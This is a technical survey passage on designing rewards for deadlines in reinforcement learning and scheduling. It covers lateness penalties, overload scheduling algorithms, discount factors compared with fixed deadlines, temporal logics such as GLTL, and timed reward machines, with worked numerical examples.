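The other rewards available to an agent also affect when it gives up on a late job. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2021) models a person's to-do list as a decision process in which each goal has a deadline and a value. It includes a "slack-off" action with a small positive reward, which a policy can use to discard goals that are not worth attaining. Once a policy chooses this action, it keeps choosing it forever. To keep the agent working, a late job therefore has to be worth more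 than the total reward the agent could earn by doing something else with the time, even if each step of the alternative earns very little.

### Jobs that are already late

The same penalties determine what happens to a job after it misses its deadline. Under the flat penalty of 4 points, further delay adds no penalty once J1 is late, so the agent puts every job that can still be on time ahead of it. If new jobs keep arriving, J1 may never run, a problem known as starvation. A capped penalty has the same effect once it reaches the cap, and under a firm deadline the agent has no incentive to finish a late job.

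A penalty that grows linearly with lateness and has no cap gives the agent some continuing reason to finish late jobs, but it can still starve long ones. Suppose a late job needs 10 units of work, and a 1-unit job, due immediately, arrives every unit of time, which keeps the agent fully busy. The agent loses 1 point per unit of time while the long job waits. If it stops to do the long job, ten short jobs pile up and it never catches up, so it loses about 10 points per unit of time from then on. The agent therefore does better to leave the long job waiting for as long as the short jobs keep arriving.

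A squared penalty protects old jobs because each further unit of lateness adds more to the penalty than the last. Delaying a job from 10 to 11 units late adds 121 − 100 = 21 points, while making an on-time job one unit late adds only 1. The agent will therefore make up to twenty other jobs one unit late to finish the old one a unit sooner. But if the agent loses only a job's 10-point reward by dropping it, it will drop any job it expects to finish more than about 3.2 units late, because the penalty would exceed the reward.

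None of these penalties guarantees a limit on how late a result can be. Erickson's *Managing Tardiness Bounds and Overload in Soft Real-Time Systems* gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft, where the flight-control software has hard deadlines and the mission-control software can be slightly late, but its lateness should be bounded. A designer can add such a limit as a separate condition. Jensen's annotated bibliography, *References*, describes a 2006 scheduler that similarly tries to give every activity a minimum level of utility with a set probability, while also maximizing total utility.

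If overload persists, no maximum delay can hold for every job. If an agent can complete 1 unit of work per unit of time but 1.1 units arrive, the backlog grows to 10 units of work after 100 units of time and to 100 after 1,000. Some work has to go undone, and unless the designer decides which, the penalties for lateness will determine it.

### When jobs arrive without warning

The agent in the four-job example has the details of every job from the start, but an online scheduler gets them only as each job arrives. Baruah and colleagues compare such a scheduler with a hypothetical one that has every job's details in advance. The online scheduler has a competitive factor of r if it always earns at least a fraction r of what the hypothetical one could earn. Baruah and colleagues proved that no online scheduler can have a competitive factor above 1/4 under overload.

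The proof uses an opponent who invents jobs in response to the scheduler's choices. A small version shows a limit of 1/3. The opponent has up to four long jobs to send, of lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, each worth its length. Each job after the first arrives just before the previous one is due, and none has time to spare, so the scheduler has to abandon one long job to start the next. If the scheduler finishes a long job instead, the opponent sends nothing after the job that has just arrived. During each of the first three long jobs, the opponent also offers a steady stream of tiny jobs. If the scheduler takes one of these, the offers stop and the scheduler earns almost nothing.

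A scheduler that knew the future would do the tiny jobs and then the last long job. If the online scheduler finishes the first long job, it earns 1, while the scheduler that knew the future earns 1 from tiny jobs and 2 from the second long job. If it waits and finishes the second, it earns 2 against 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Finishing the third or the fourth earns it 3 against 9. It gets exactly a third whichever long job it finishes, and longer sequences lower the limit towards a quarter.

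The 1/4 limit is a worst case that assumes one processor, firm deadlines, no reward for partial work and jobs whose value is proportional to their length. It also assumes a heavy overload. The limit is 0.385 when the work that arrives and falls due within any period only slightly exceeds the time available, about 0.36 when there are 10 units of work for 9 units of time, and 0.25 when there is twice as much work as time. Baruah and Haritsa add in *Scheduling for overload in real-time systems* that the 0.25 limit applies when deadlines can be arbitrarily tight, and that schedulers can do better when every job has a minimum amount of slack. A designer who sets the deadlines can therefore help the agent by leaving some slack in every job.

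Unequal values make the guarantee worse. Let k be the highest value per unit of work divided by the lowest. The limit is then

1/(1 + √k)²,

which is 0.25 for k = 1, 0.17 for k = 2 and about 0.06 for k = 10. Koren's thesis presents an algorithm called D-over, from joint work with Dennis Shasha, that reaches this limit exactly. It also earns the full value whenever all the deadlines can be met. D-over assumes that jobs are independent, that switching between them is free, and that the scheduler knows each job's value, length and deadline on arrival.

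An earlier algorithm by Baruah and colleagues, D*, shows how a scheduler can avoid abandoning one job after another and finishing none. It follows earliest-deadline-first until a waiting job has to start at once to be on time. If the current job has no slack either, D* switches only if the waiting job is worth more than the current job plus all the jobs D* has abandoned since it last completed one. For example, if D* is working on a job worth 10 and one worth 11 becomes urgent, it switches. If a job worth 12 then becomes urgent, D* continues with the job worth 11, because 12 is less than 10 + 11.

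Baruah and colleagues also compared D* in simulation with Locke's heuristic, which drops the jobs with the lowest value per unit of remaining work. The two performed similarly in most settings, but D* did much better when work came in bursts. In one test, each burst had ten 5-unit jobs and one 100-unit job. D* collected 68.7 per cent of the total value, while Locke's heuristic collected 3.3 per cent, which is what one short job per burst would earn. A designer who tests an agent only on steady arrivals would miss this kind of failure.

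These guarantees do not require firm deadlines. Koren adapted D-over to jobs that lose value in steps, and the adapted algorithm has the same competitive factor. For example, if values are scaled so that the least valuable work is worth 1 per unit, an 8-unit job worth 64 on time is worth 32 if it is up to 4 units late, 16 if it is more than 4 and up to 6 units late, and nothing after that. Koren left open whether another scheduler could do better when late work still has value.

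Uncertain run times are a bigger problem, and agents rarely know how long an open-ended task will take. In one of Koren's examples, a small job takes 1 unit of time, is worth 1 and is due at time 1. A large job takes between 199 and 200 units, is worth 200 and is due at time 200. If the large job takes 199 units, the scheduler can finish both. A scheduler guaranteed to meet every deadline whenever possible must therefore run the small job first. But if the large job then takes the full 200 units, it misses its deadline, and the total value is 1 instead of 200. Koren proved that when run times are uncertain, no online scheduler can provide this guarantee and also guarantee any fixed fraction of the achievable value under overload.

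The loss is so large because the deadlines are firm. If each unit of time late deducted only 1 point, the scheduler could run the small job first, finish the large one at time 201 and earn 1 + 199 = 200 points.

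## Choosing a discount factor when there is a deadline

Lowering the discount factor or penalizing the agent for every step gives it a reason to finish sooner. Neither change depends on the deadline, so the agent can become faster and still miss it.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing within 5 steps. The table compares that deadline with using a discount factor of 0.8 and no deadline.

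| Step on which the agent finishes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under the deadline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value with γ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The discount reduces the agent's return by 0.59 if it finishes at step 5 instead of step 1, even though both are on time. Delaying from step 5 to step 6 misses the deadline but reduces the return by only another 0.08.

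### Discounting as a random deadline

Imagine a run without discounting that may end after any step, with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. The first step always takes place. Step n takes place only if the run has survived n − 1 chances to end, which has probability γⁿ⁻¹. A reward rₙ on step n therefore adds γⁿ⁻¹rₙ to the expected total, and the sum over all steps is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

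which is the discounted return. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove this equivalence and trace it back to a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman. It holds only on average. The same policy is best in both versions, but a single run with a random end may stop just before a large reward and earn nothing.

The expected number of steps in such a run is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), known as the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond it still count, since at γ = 0.99 a reward delayed by 100 steps keeps 37 per cent of its weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total weight. This is log ε / log γ, rounded up, which gives 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 per cent.

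With a random deadline of this kind, the expected time remaining stays constant. After 90 steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 can still expect another 100, whereas an agent with a fixed deadline at step 100 has 10 left. The discounted agent therefore does not need to track time and has no additional reason to hurry as the steps pass.

Other distributions of episode length give other discount curves. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) weights each step by the probability that the episode lasts at least that long. A fixed deadline then gives a weight of 1 up to the deadline and 0 afterwards, which no value of γ can produce.

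If a process can end at random, its lifetime determines γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a plant that is controlled hourly and has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. That is 175,200 steps, so γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7 and γ is about 0.999998. With γ = 0.99, the controller's effective horizon would be only about four days. The calculation assumes that the agent cannot affect when the process ends. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the agent can, as it would be for a robot that can run down its own battery.

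### Temporal operators that expire

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) adds random deadlines to temporal logic. In geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), each "eventually" or "always" operator has a constant probability of expiring at every step. "Eventually answer" succeeds if the answer comes before the operator expires, and "always safe" succeeds if the operator expires before anything unsafe happens.

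Letting operators expire at random, as GLTL does, saves memory because the specification needs no extra states to count steps. Policies that satisfy GLTL formulas also tend to be quick, since every additional step is another chance for an operator to expire. But an "eventually" that expires with probability 0.2 per step lasts 5 steps on average, which is different from requiring the event "within 5 steps".

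GLTL corrects one distortion that discounted rewards can cause. In an example by Littman and colleagues, an agent chooses between two routes. The first passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. The second avoids bad states with probability 1 − p, but otherwise traps the agent in one forever. The designer wants the highest chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, so the agent should always take the second route.

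With γ = 0.8, the effective horizon is 5 steps, so a penalty of r per step in a bad state adds up to 5r for a trapped agent. At p = 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.5r on the desired route and r on the other route, and any r above 0.16 makes the agent choose the desired route. At p = 0.3, the expected penalty on the desired route rises to 1.5r, so no value of r works. A GLTL formula fails at the first bad state and later bad states make no difference, so the desired route is better at any p below 1.

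### Why no discount factor makes the agent punctual

In *Getting to school on time*, an honours thesis at the University of Sydney, Braun (2021) gives a small problem in which discounting cannot produce the best policy. The agent has 3 steps to reach a goal. It starts in state s0 or s1 with equal probability and reaches state s3 after one step from s0 or two from s1, so it is equally likely to arrive at s3 with two steps left or one.

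In s3, the agent has two actions. Action a always reaches the goal but takes two steps. Action b takes one step and reaches the goal with probability 0.5; otherwise, the agent enters a state it can never leave.

| Choice in s3 | Success with two steps left | Success with one step left | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always b | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| a with two steps left, b with one | 100% | 50% | **75%** |

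Choosing at random does not help an agent that sees only its current state. If it picks action a with probability q, it succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)/2 when two steps are left and (1 − q)/2 when one is left. The average is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 for every q.

Suppose the agent ignores the deadline and uses a discount factor instead. In s3, action a is worth γ because its reward comes one step later, and b is worth 0.5. The agent therefore always chooses a if γ is above 0.5 and always chooses b if it is below. Lowering γ past 0.5 leaves the chance of reaching the goal on time at 50 per cent but cuts the chance of ever reaching it from 100 per cent to 50.

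A penalty of c per step has no better result, though the value of c at which the agent changes its choice depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose every step incurs the penalty, including the one that reaches the goal, and there is no discounting. If failure ends the run, a is worth 1 − 2c and b is worth 0.5 − c, so the agent switches to b when c exceeds ½. (Braun mentions a penalty of ⅔, which is more than enough under this convention.) Both actions are worth 0 at c = ½, so any penalty large enough to make the agent switch makes both values negative, and an agent that could end the run without a penalty would do that instead.

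If the failed state keeps charging c forever, the expected cost of b is infinite without discounting, so the agent always chooses a. With γ below 1, the value of b minus the value of a is

(0.5 − γ) × (1 + cγ/(1 − γ)).

The second factor is always positive, so the agent still switches at γ = 0.5, whatever the size of c. It does not reach 75 per cent in any of these cases, because it has to take the same action for both amounts of remaining time.

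### Gambling when time is short

Braun's larger example is Frozen Lake, a five-by-five grid in which the agent has to rescue a friend who has fallen through the ice. A safe path takes 7 steps. Shortcuts cross the ice, but on slippery squares the agent moves as intended only half the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, possibly into a trap.

Without discounting, the best policy follows the safe path. At γ = 0.9 the agent leaves it after two steps, at 0.75 after one, and at 0.6 immediately. At γ = 0.9, taking the shortcut raises the value only slightly, from 0.9⁶ = 0.531 for the safe path to 0.538. If the deadline is 7 steps or more, the safe path always arrives on time, so the agent risks drowning for a speed-up that the deadline doesn't require.

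Braun also tried a penalty of 0.1 per step with γ = 0.999. An agent that falls into a trap keeps receiving the penalty, so it loses about 100 points in total. The value of one ice square beside the traps drops from 0.75 to −24.7. The penalty was meant to hurry the agent, but it made the shortcut less attractive, and the best policy from the start is the safe path.

A time-aware agent also takes risks, but only when the deadline leaves no safe way to succeed. From the start of Frozen Lake, its best chance of arriving on time is 100 per cent if it has 7 steps, 62 per cent with 6, 36 per cent with 5 and 18 per cent with 4.

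As in Queue of Cars, an accident is no worse for the agent than lateness unless the designer adds a penalty for it. Suppose a risky action succeeds on time with probability p and otherwise causes an accident, while the safe action is certain to be late and earns nothing. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of k for an accident, the risky action has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)k, so the agent takes it whenever k is below p/(1 − p). A penalty of 1 deters risky actions with less than a 50 per cent chance of success, but deterring those with less than a 90 per cent chance takes a penalty of 9. Partial credit for late results also helps. If a late arrival earns half the reward, the agent refuses any risky action with less than a 50 per cent chance of success, even without an accident penalty.

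### Combining a discount with a deadline

When there is a deadline, the effect of discounting depends on when the reward arrives. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyses episodes with a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every episode runs to the same step H, discounting multiplies the reward for every success by γᴴ, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

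Many simulators end an episode as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. If success earns a reward of 1, success at step T is then worth γᵀ. With γ = 0.99 and a deadline at step 100, the agent prefers a 40 per cent chance of success on the first step (worth 0.396) to certain success on the last step (worth 0.37).

Setting γ to 1 removes this distortion, and the return stays finite because the episode ends. Braun proves that if γ is 1 and the agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the task within H steps, the best time-dependent policy also has the highest probability of finishing on time.

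If the training method needs γ below 1, Adalat and colleagues give a safe range. With

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H),

the discounted return differs from the probability of on-time success by at most ξ. The policy with the highest discounted return is therefore at most ξ short of the best possible on-time success. For a deadline of 100 steps and a loss of at most 1 percentage point, γ must be at least 0.9999. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows a loss of 63 points.

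A discount this slight can be useful for breaking ties. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used discounting to shorten the reasoning of language models on mathematics problems. For γ close to 1, they show that the return is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. As γ approaches 1, p decides between policies, and L matters only when p is equal. In their experiments, the models' responses became substantially shorter while accuracy matched that of training without a discount.

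How close the discount factor γ must be to 1 depends on the task. If one policy always succeeds on step 3 and another succeeds on step 2 with probability 0.95, their returns are γ² and 0.95γ, so the reliable policy wins only if γ is above 0.95. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting, but the two can differ if failure ends the run, because a step penalty gives a quick failure a higher return than a slow one, while discounting gives both a return of 0.

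Discounting distorts soft deadlines more easily than hard ones. Suppose a result is worth 10 points until step 100 and then loses 0.05 points per step. At γ = 0.99, discounting alone takes off 1 per cent per step of delay, or about 0.1 points, which is twice the intended lateness penalty. It also applies before the deadline, when the designer wanted no penalty. Discounting can also cause stalling by making it worthwhile to postpone costs.

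A designer should use γ = 1 when the run has a fixed end, the agent can observe the remaining time, and the deadline and lateness penalty express everything that matters about timing. Without a deadline, γ = 1 can leave the agent with no incentive to reach the goal. In Frozen Lake, every square on the safe path is then worth 1, so an agent that moves to the neighboring square with the highest value may wander along the path forever.

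### "As soon as possible" and "in time"

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for computer-controlled machines. They call a policy deadline-safe if it reaches the target by the deadline from every starting point, and "as soon as possible" if no other policy gets there sooner. In their simplest example, the agent has two steps to move from A to B. It can move at once or wait one step and then move. Both policies are deadline-safe, but only moving at once is "as soon as possible".

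They also prove that if any deadline-safe policy exists, every fastest policy is deadline-safe. Their definitions assume that an action always has the same result in the same state. Braun's example shows why this assumption matters. With two steps left, the faster action fails half the time, while the slower one is always on time.

Without discounting, their reward function gives every on-time run the same total of 10 points. The agent earns points for getting closer to the target, then loses those points over the steps that remain after it arrives. It therefore gains nothing extra by arriving sooner, so the designer can reward other uses of the spare time, such as gentler movement.

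Liu and colleagues compared this reward with a temporal-logic reward that encourages speed. On a simulated motor that had to reach a position and avoid an unsafe region, their method met a 15-step deadline in 86.5 per cent of tests, against 76.1 per cent for the speed-based reward. With a 30-step deadline, the figures were 100 and 99.9 per cent. Their proof implies that a perfectly trained fastest policy would be on time whenever a deadline-safe policy exists, so the gap at 15 steps probably reflects how well the agents learned. Their method also added the remaining time to the agent's input, which may explain some of the gain.

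### What discounted temporal logic changes

Discounting makes linear temporal logic (LTL) easier to learn from. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of LTL with a discount factor λ on each temporal operator. "Eventually p" is worth λⁿ if p first holds after n steps, and "always p" is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first fails after n steps. Two formulas joined by "and" are worth the lower of their two values.

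Plain LTL is not PAC-learnable, which means no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of mistakes fixed in advance. Suppose an agent must stay in a safe state forever. One action always keeps it there, and the other gives it a small probability δ of leaving at each step. Always taking the first action meets the objective with probability 1, and always taking the second meets it with probability 0, but the number of trials needed to tell the two actions apart grows without limit as δ shrinks.

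Under discounted LTL, confusing the two does little harm. With λ = 0.99 and a δ of one in a million, the risky action is worth about 0.9999. Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable, using an algorithm that ignores everything after log ε / log λ steps, where ε is the acceptable error. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 1 per cent, that is again 459 steps.

Discounting changes what the specification means. An agent that always takes the risky action will almost surely leave the safe state eventually, yet it gets a nearly perfect score for "always safe". Contradictory requirements can also be partly satisfied. Suppose an agent must always keep a door closed and eventually let a visitor in through it, which is impossible in plain LTL. With λ = 0.99, the best policy keeps the door closed for about 69 steps and then opens it, because λ⁶⁹ is about 0.5 and both halves of the formula then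 have the same value. At λ = 0.999 it waits about 693 steps, so the discount factor sets an opening time that isn't in the specification.

The agent has to count steps to follow such a policy, so discounting does not always remove the need for a clock. Alur and colleagues prove that if all operators share one discount factor λ, a reward machine with finitely many stages can express the formula. If the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

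They also criticise GLTL for unclear semantics when temporal operators are nested. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) defines the semantics formally, giving each expiring operator its own stream of random expiry events, and proves that GLTL objectives are PAC-learnable.

Using a fixed horizon is another way to make temporal logic learnable. Alur and colleagues note that it allows simple algorithms and needs only finite automata, but that it makes some different formulas equivalent. On a finite run, "always eventually p" and "eventually always p" both mean that p holds at the last step. This matters little for a task with a real deadline, and "within 100 steps" keeps its exact meaning.

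## Building a timed reward the agent can learn from

A discount factor doesn't specify when a deadline falls, so the reward itself has to depend on time. Roy and colleagues do this with timed reward machines, which add clocks to reward machines. These clocks measure elapsed time, whereas those in *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi) select which steps a reward machine receives.

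### The parts of a timed reward machine

A timed reward machine has the states, guards and clock resets of a timed automaton. The designer can attach rewards to both transitions and states. The agent earns a transition's reward once each time it takes the transition, and a state's reward for each unit of time it waits there. Both kinds of reward can be negative and can depend on the environment, so waiting can carry a larger penalty in one place than in another.

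The machine below gives 10 points for an answer within 5 seconds of a request and 6 points for one up to 2 seconds late. Each second in the *waiting* state subtracts 0.1 points.

| State | Event | Guard | Reset | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | request | none | x | 0 | waiting |
| waiting | answer | x ≤ 5 | none | 10 | idle |
| waiting | answer | 5 < x ≤ 7 | none | 6 | idle |
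| waiting | answer | x > 7 | none | 0 | idle |
| waiting | anything else | none | none | −0.1 | waiting |

The guards for an answer must not overlap, or the same answer could earn two different rewards. The reward for answering depends on the clock only through these guards, so a penalty that grows with every second of lateness needs a separate transition for each second.

Unlike with an ordinary reward machine, the agent chooses how long to wait before it acts. Each choice is a pair (d, a), which means "wait for d units of time, then take action a". The action takes one more unit, so the clocks advance by d + 1.

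### How waiting affects the return

The return of a run is

G = Σ γ^(tᵢ) × (transition rewardᵢ + waiting rewardᵢ),

where tᵢ is the time at which the agent makes choice i, before it starts to wait. If a state's reward is c per unit of time, waiting d whole units there earns

c(1 + γ + … + γᵈ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ).

In continuous time, the denominator is −ln γ instead.

Roy and colleagues compare two runs with the same actions at γ = 0.9. The agent passes through three locations, where it loses 2, 1 and 4 points, respectively, per unit of time it waits. It earns 5 points for leaving the first location, nothing for leaving the second, and 10 for leaving the third. In both runs, the agent waits 2 units at the first location and 1 unit later on, and it finishes at time 6.

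| | Later wait in the second place | Later wait in the third place |
|---|---|---|
| First move | 5 − 2(1 + 0.9) = 1.20 | 5 − 2(1 + 0.9) = 1.20 |
| Second move | 0.9³ × (0 − 1) = −0.73 | 0 |
| Third move | 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90 | 0.9⁴ × (10 − 4) = 3.94 |
| Return | **6.4** | **5.1** |

The first run has the higher return because waiting in the second place carries a smaller penalty, even though discounting favours the other run. The formula discounts each reward only up to the start of the wait before it, so the final 10 points count for 6.56 when the agent waits in the third place and 5.90 when it waits in the second, although it earns them at the same time in both runs. If the penalty were the same in both places, the agent would prefer to wait just before the rewarded move. A designer can remove this preference by multiplying each transition reward by γᵈ.

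The formula also lets an agent avoid state costs by filling time with useless actions, because those costs apply only while the agent waits, not during the unit of time that each action takes. The last row of the answering machine closes this loophole by deducting 0.1 points for any action other than an answer.

### Learning with clocks in the state

The agent's input has to combine the environment state s, the machine state u and the clock readings v. Roy and colleagues train it with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns, one for each combination of state and choice. After the agent makes choice (d, a), receives reward R and reaches the new state (s′, u′, v′), the algorithm updates the estimate:

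Q((s, u, v), (d, a)) ← Q((s, u, v), (d, a)) + α[R + γ^(d+1) max Q((s′, u′, v′), (d′, a′)) − Q((s, u, v), (d, a))].

The maximum is over all next choices (d′, a′), and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

Ordinary Q-learning discounts future rewards by γ, but this update discounts them by γ^(d+1), where d is how long the agent waits before acting. At γ = 0.9, future rewards are multiplied by 0.9 if the agent acts at once and by 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 if it first waits 3 units. If the designer left the exponent at 1, waiting longer would not reduce the value of later rewards.

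With whole-number clocks, this method converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying every choice in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof assumes that the environment does not change while the agent waits, since the probabilities of the next state depend on s and a but not on d. This assumption is reasonable for a robot alone in a warehouse, but not for a taxi whose passenger may give up and leave.

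The same assumption allows a shortcut called counterfactual imagining. After a taxi waits 2 units and drives to the next square, the program can calculate what the taxi would have earned with a different wait or different clock readings, and update those estimates too. To limit the number of imagined cases, Roy and colleagues consider only clock readings close to the real ones and waits that satisfy a guard. If the environment changes during a wait, the imagined cases may be wrong.

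### A taxi with a speed rule and a deadline

In Roy and colleagues' main example, a taxi in heavy traffic should drive slowly, but must pick up a passenger by time 14 and then drive to the destination. To reward slow driving, a move earns more if it satisfies the guard x > 1. The pickup has the guard y ≤ 14, which sets the deadline.

Suppose clock x restarts with every move. With whole-number clocks, a fast move takes 1 unit and a slow move takes at least 2. If the taxi needs ten moves to reach and pick up the passenger, it has 4 units to spare, so at most four of the ten can be slow. The taxi earns the extra reward once per slow move, so it gains nothing by waiting longer than the guard requires. But it may gain by stalling with unnecessary slow moves.

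In continuous time, x > 1 hardly restricts the taxi's speed. A move with a wait of 0.001 takes 1.001 units and counts as slow, so all ten moves can earn the extra reward while the taxi drives at almost full speed. A designer who wants it to drive at half speed can write x ≥ 2.

### Why a strict guard can leave no best policy

Another of Roy and colleagues' examples has two moves. The agent earns 5 points for the first move if it waits beforehand and loses 10 if it doesn't. It earns 7 points for the second move if its total wait is less than 1 unit and loses 10 otherwise. The agent also loses 1 point per unit of waiting, and γ is 0.9.

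With whole-number clocks, the agent always fails one of the two conditions. Its return is −3.7 if it never waits and −4.1 if it waits 1 unit before the first move. In continuous time it can satisfy both by waiting a fraction of a unit before the first move:

| Wait | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 10.490 | 11.134 | 11.283 | 11.298 |

As the wait shrinks, the return approaches 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 11.3 but never reaches it, because a wait of exactly 0 fails the first condition. Whatever wait the agent chooses, waiting half as long would earn a higher return, so there is no best policy.

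Cutting the wait from 0.1 to almost nothing gains about 0.17 points, whereas missing the first condition loses 15. On a real machine with an imprecise timer, waiting 0.1 is therefore better if it reduces the chance of a miss by more than about 1 percentage point. Roy and colleagues' model has no timing errors, so an agent trained in it has no reason to leave a margin. The designer can add timing errors to the simulator or change the guard to require a wait of at least 0.1. With that guard, a best policy exists, and it waits exactly 0.1.

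### Acting at the edge of a window

An agent that can act at any time in a window tends to act at the start or the end of it. Suppose the choice of moment does not affect which rewards are available later. The return from waiting d units is then A + Bγᵈ, where A and B are constants, because the waiting reward and the discount on later rewards depend on d only through γᵈ. Unless B is 0, this return either always rises or always falls as d grows, so the best moment is at one end of the window.

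For example, suppose an agent schedules a lorry that may unload between seven and nine and has more paid work to do afterwards. The agent will have it unload at seven if waiting loses money overall, or at nine if waiting earns more than the delay loses. The agent has no reason to choose eight, so if eight suits the warehouse staff best, the designer has to include that in the reward.

Roy and colleagues use this tendency to make learning in continuous time practical. Their corner-point abstraction records which clock region the agent is in and a nearby whole-number point, called a corner, so "exactly 1" and "just after 1" are separate entries in the table. The agent chooses a whole-number delay and one of the regions next to the resulting corner. The simplest alternative is to divide time into a grid, but a grid of 0.2 units cannot represent a wait of 0.01, and finer grids make the table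 larger.

In the two-move example, the agent can choose "just after 0", which has a value of 11.3 in the table. To do so, it has to wait a tiny positive time. Roy and colleagues prove that for runs of limited length, the loss from this approximation can be as small as the designer likes if the agent acts close enough to the corners.

### Limiting how long the agent can wait

Learning also requires a longest wait, or the agent would have infinitely many choices. Guards treat all clock readings above their largest constant, M, alike, so shortening every wait above M to M leaves the machine's transitions unchanged. Roy and colleagues prove that it doesn't lower the return either, under two conditions:

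- Every state reward is negative, so waiting always has a cost.
- At every choice in the original run, the discounted return from then on is positive.

If a state has a positive reward, the agent may gain by waiting longer than M. If the remaining return is negative, it may gain by postponing the loss. Suppose the agent loses 10 points one step after it acts and 0.5 points for each unit it waits, and γ is 0.9. Its return from waiting d units is −5 − 4 × 0.9ᵈ. This is −9 if the agent acts at once and −7.9 if it waits 3 units, and it approaches −5 as the wait grows. Any limit on waiting therefore lowers the return this agent can reach.

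In their experiments, Roy and colleagues set the longest wait to the largest constant in any guard that requires a minimum or exact time. Deadlines don't count, because the agent doesn't need to wait to meet them. The taxi with guards x > 1 and y ≤ 14 needs only waits of 0 and 1 in whole-number time.

### How the learning problem grows

A whole-number clock with largest constant M has M + 2 possible readings: 0 to M and "above M". The size of the learning problem is the number of environment states times the number of machine states times the number of readings of each clock. In one of Roy and colleagues' tasks, the taxi environment has 500 states, the machine has 6 and there are 17 clock readings (as for one clock with M = 15), which makes 51,000 combinations. Adding a second clock of the same size would raise the total to 867,000. Keeping one clock but measuring time in tenths of a unit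 would raise M to 150 and the total to 456,000.

The corner-point method makes the problem larger still, but the agent visits only a small part of it because most combinations are unreachable.

| Task | Combinations, whole-number clocks | Visited | Combinations, corner points | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first machine | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, second machine | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
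| Frozen Lake, first machine | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen Lake, second machine | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

Training took between 35 seconds and 6 minutes per task.

### What the experiments found

Roy and colleagues used an eight-by-eight version of Frozen Lake with ten holes, where the agent had to visit three goals in order while moving slowly. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8. In Taxi, one task added a stop at a green location between pickup and drop-off. All experiments used γ = 0.999 and at most 300,000 steps, and the results are averages of ten runs.

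Counterfactual imagining shortened episodes and significantly raised the return in both environments, with both whole-number clocks and corner points. The corner-point method consistently had a higher return than whole-number clocks, grids of 0.5 and 0.2 units, and ordinary reward machines. Roy and colleagues attribute this to guards such as y > 1, which reward acting just after a whole number. Agents with ordinary reward machines finished fastest but performed worst, because they could not wait and so broke several timing rules.

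Another experiment tested how often the agent should receive a reward. The taxi had to wait at least 12 time units before picking up the passenger, reach the green location within the next 15, and drop the passenger off within 15 more. When the only reward was 1 point for completing the whole task, the agent failed to learn it reliably. With additional rewards for each stage, it learned the task.

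Adalat and Belardinelli found a similar but less consistent benefit from graded rewards in tasks without explicit time bounds. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, task completion was 95 per cent with graded rewards and 5 per cent with pass-or-fail rewards. On Frozen Lake, pass-or-fail rewards did slightly better, at 62 per cent compared with 59 per cent for graded rewards.

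Rewards for individual stages can change which policy is best. Suppose each of three stages earns 1 point. A policy that always completes exactly two stages earns 2 points, while one that completes all three 60% of the time and none otherwise earns an average of 1.8. The agent prefers the first policy, even though it never finishes the task.

Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem. The designer assigns a number φ, called a potential, to every combined state and adds

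γ^(d+1) φ(new state) − φ(old state)

to the reward at each step. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for the first and last potentials. If φ is 0 wherever a run can end, they change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Falah, Guha and Trivedi, in *Continuous-Time Reward Machines*, prove a similar result for steps of random length, where a step that lasts τ units has the discount e^(−ατ) instead of γ^(d+1).

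### Machines for random durations

In a continuous-time reward machine, the agent chooses an action but not how long it takes. The duration is drawn from an exponential distribution whose rate can depend on the environment, the action and the machine's state. In one of Falah and colleagues' examples, a vehicle collects medical supplies and takes them to a hospital, and its travel times change once the supplies are on board.

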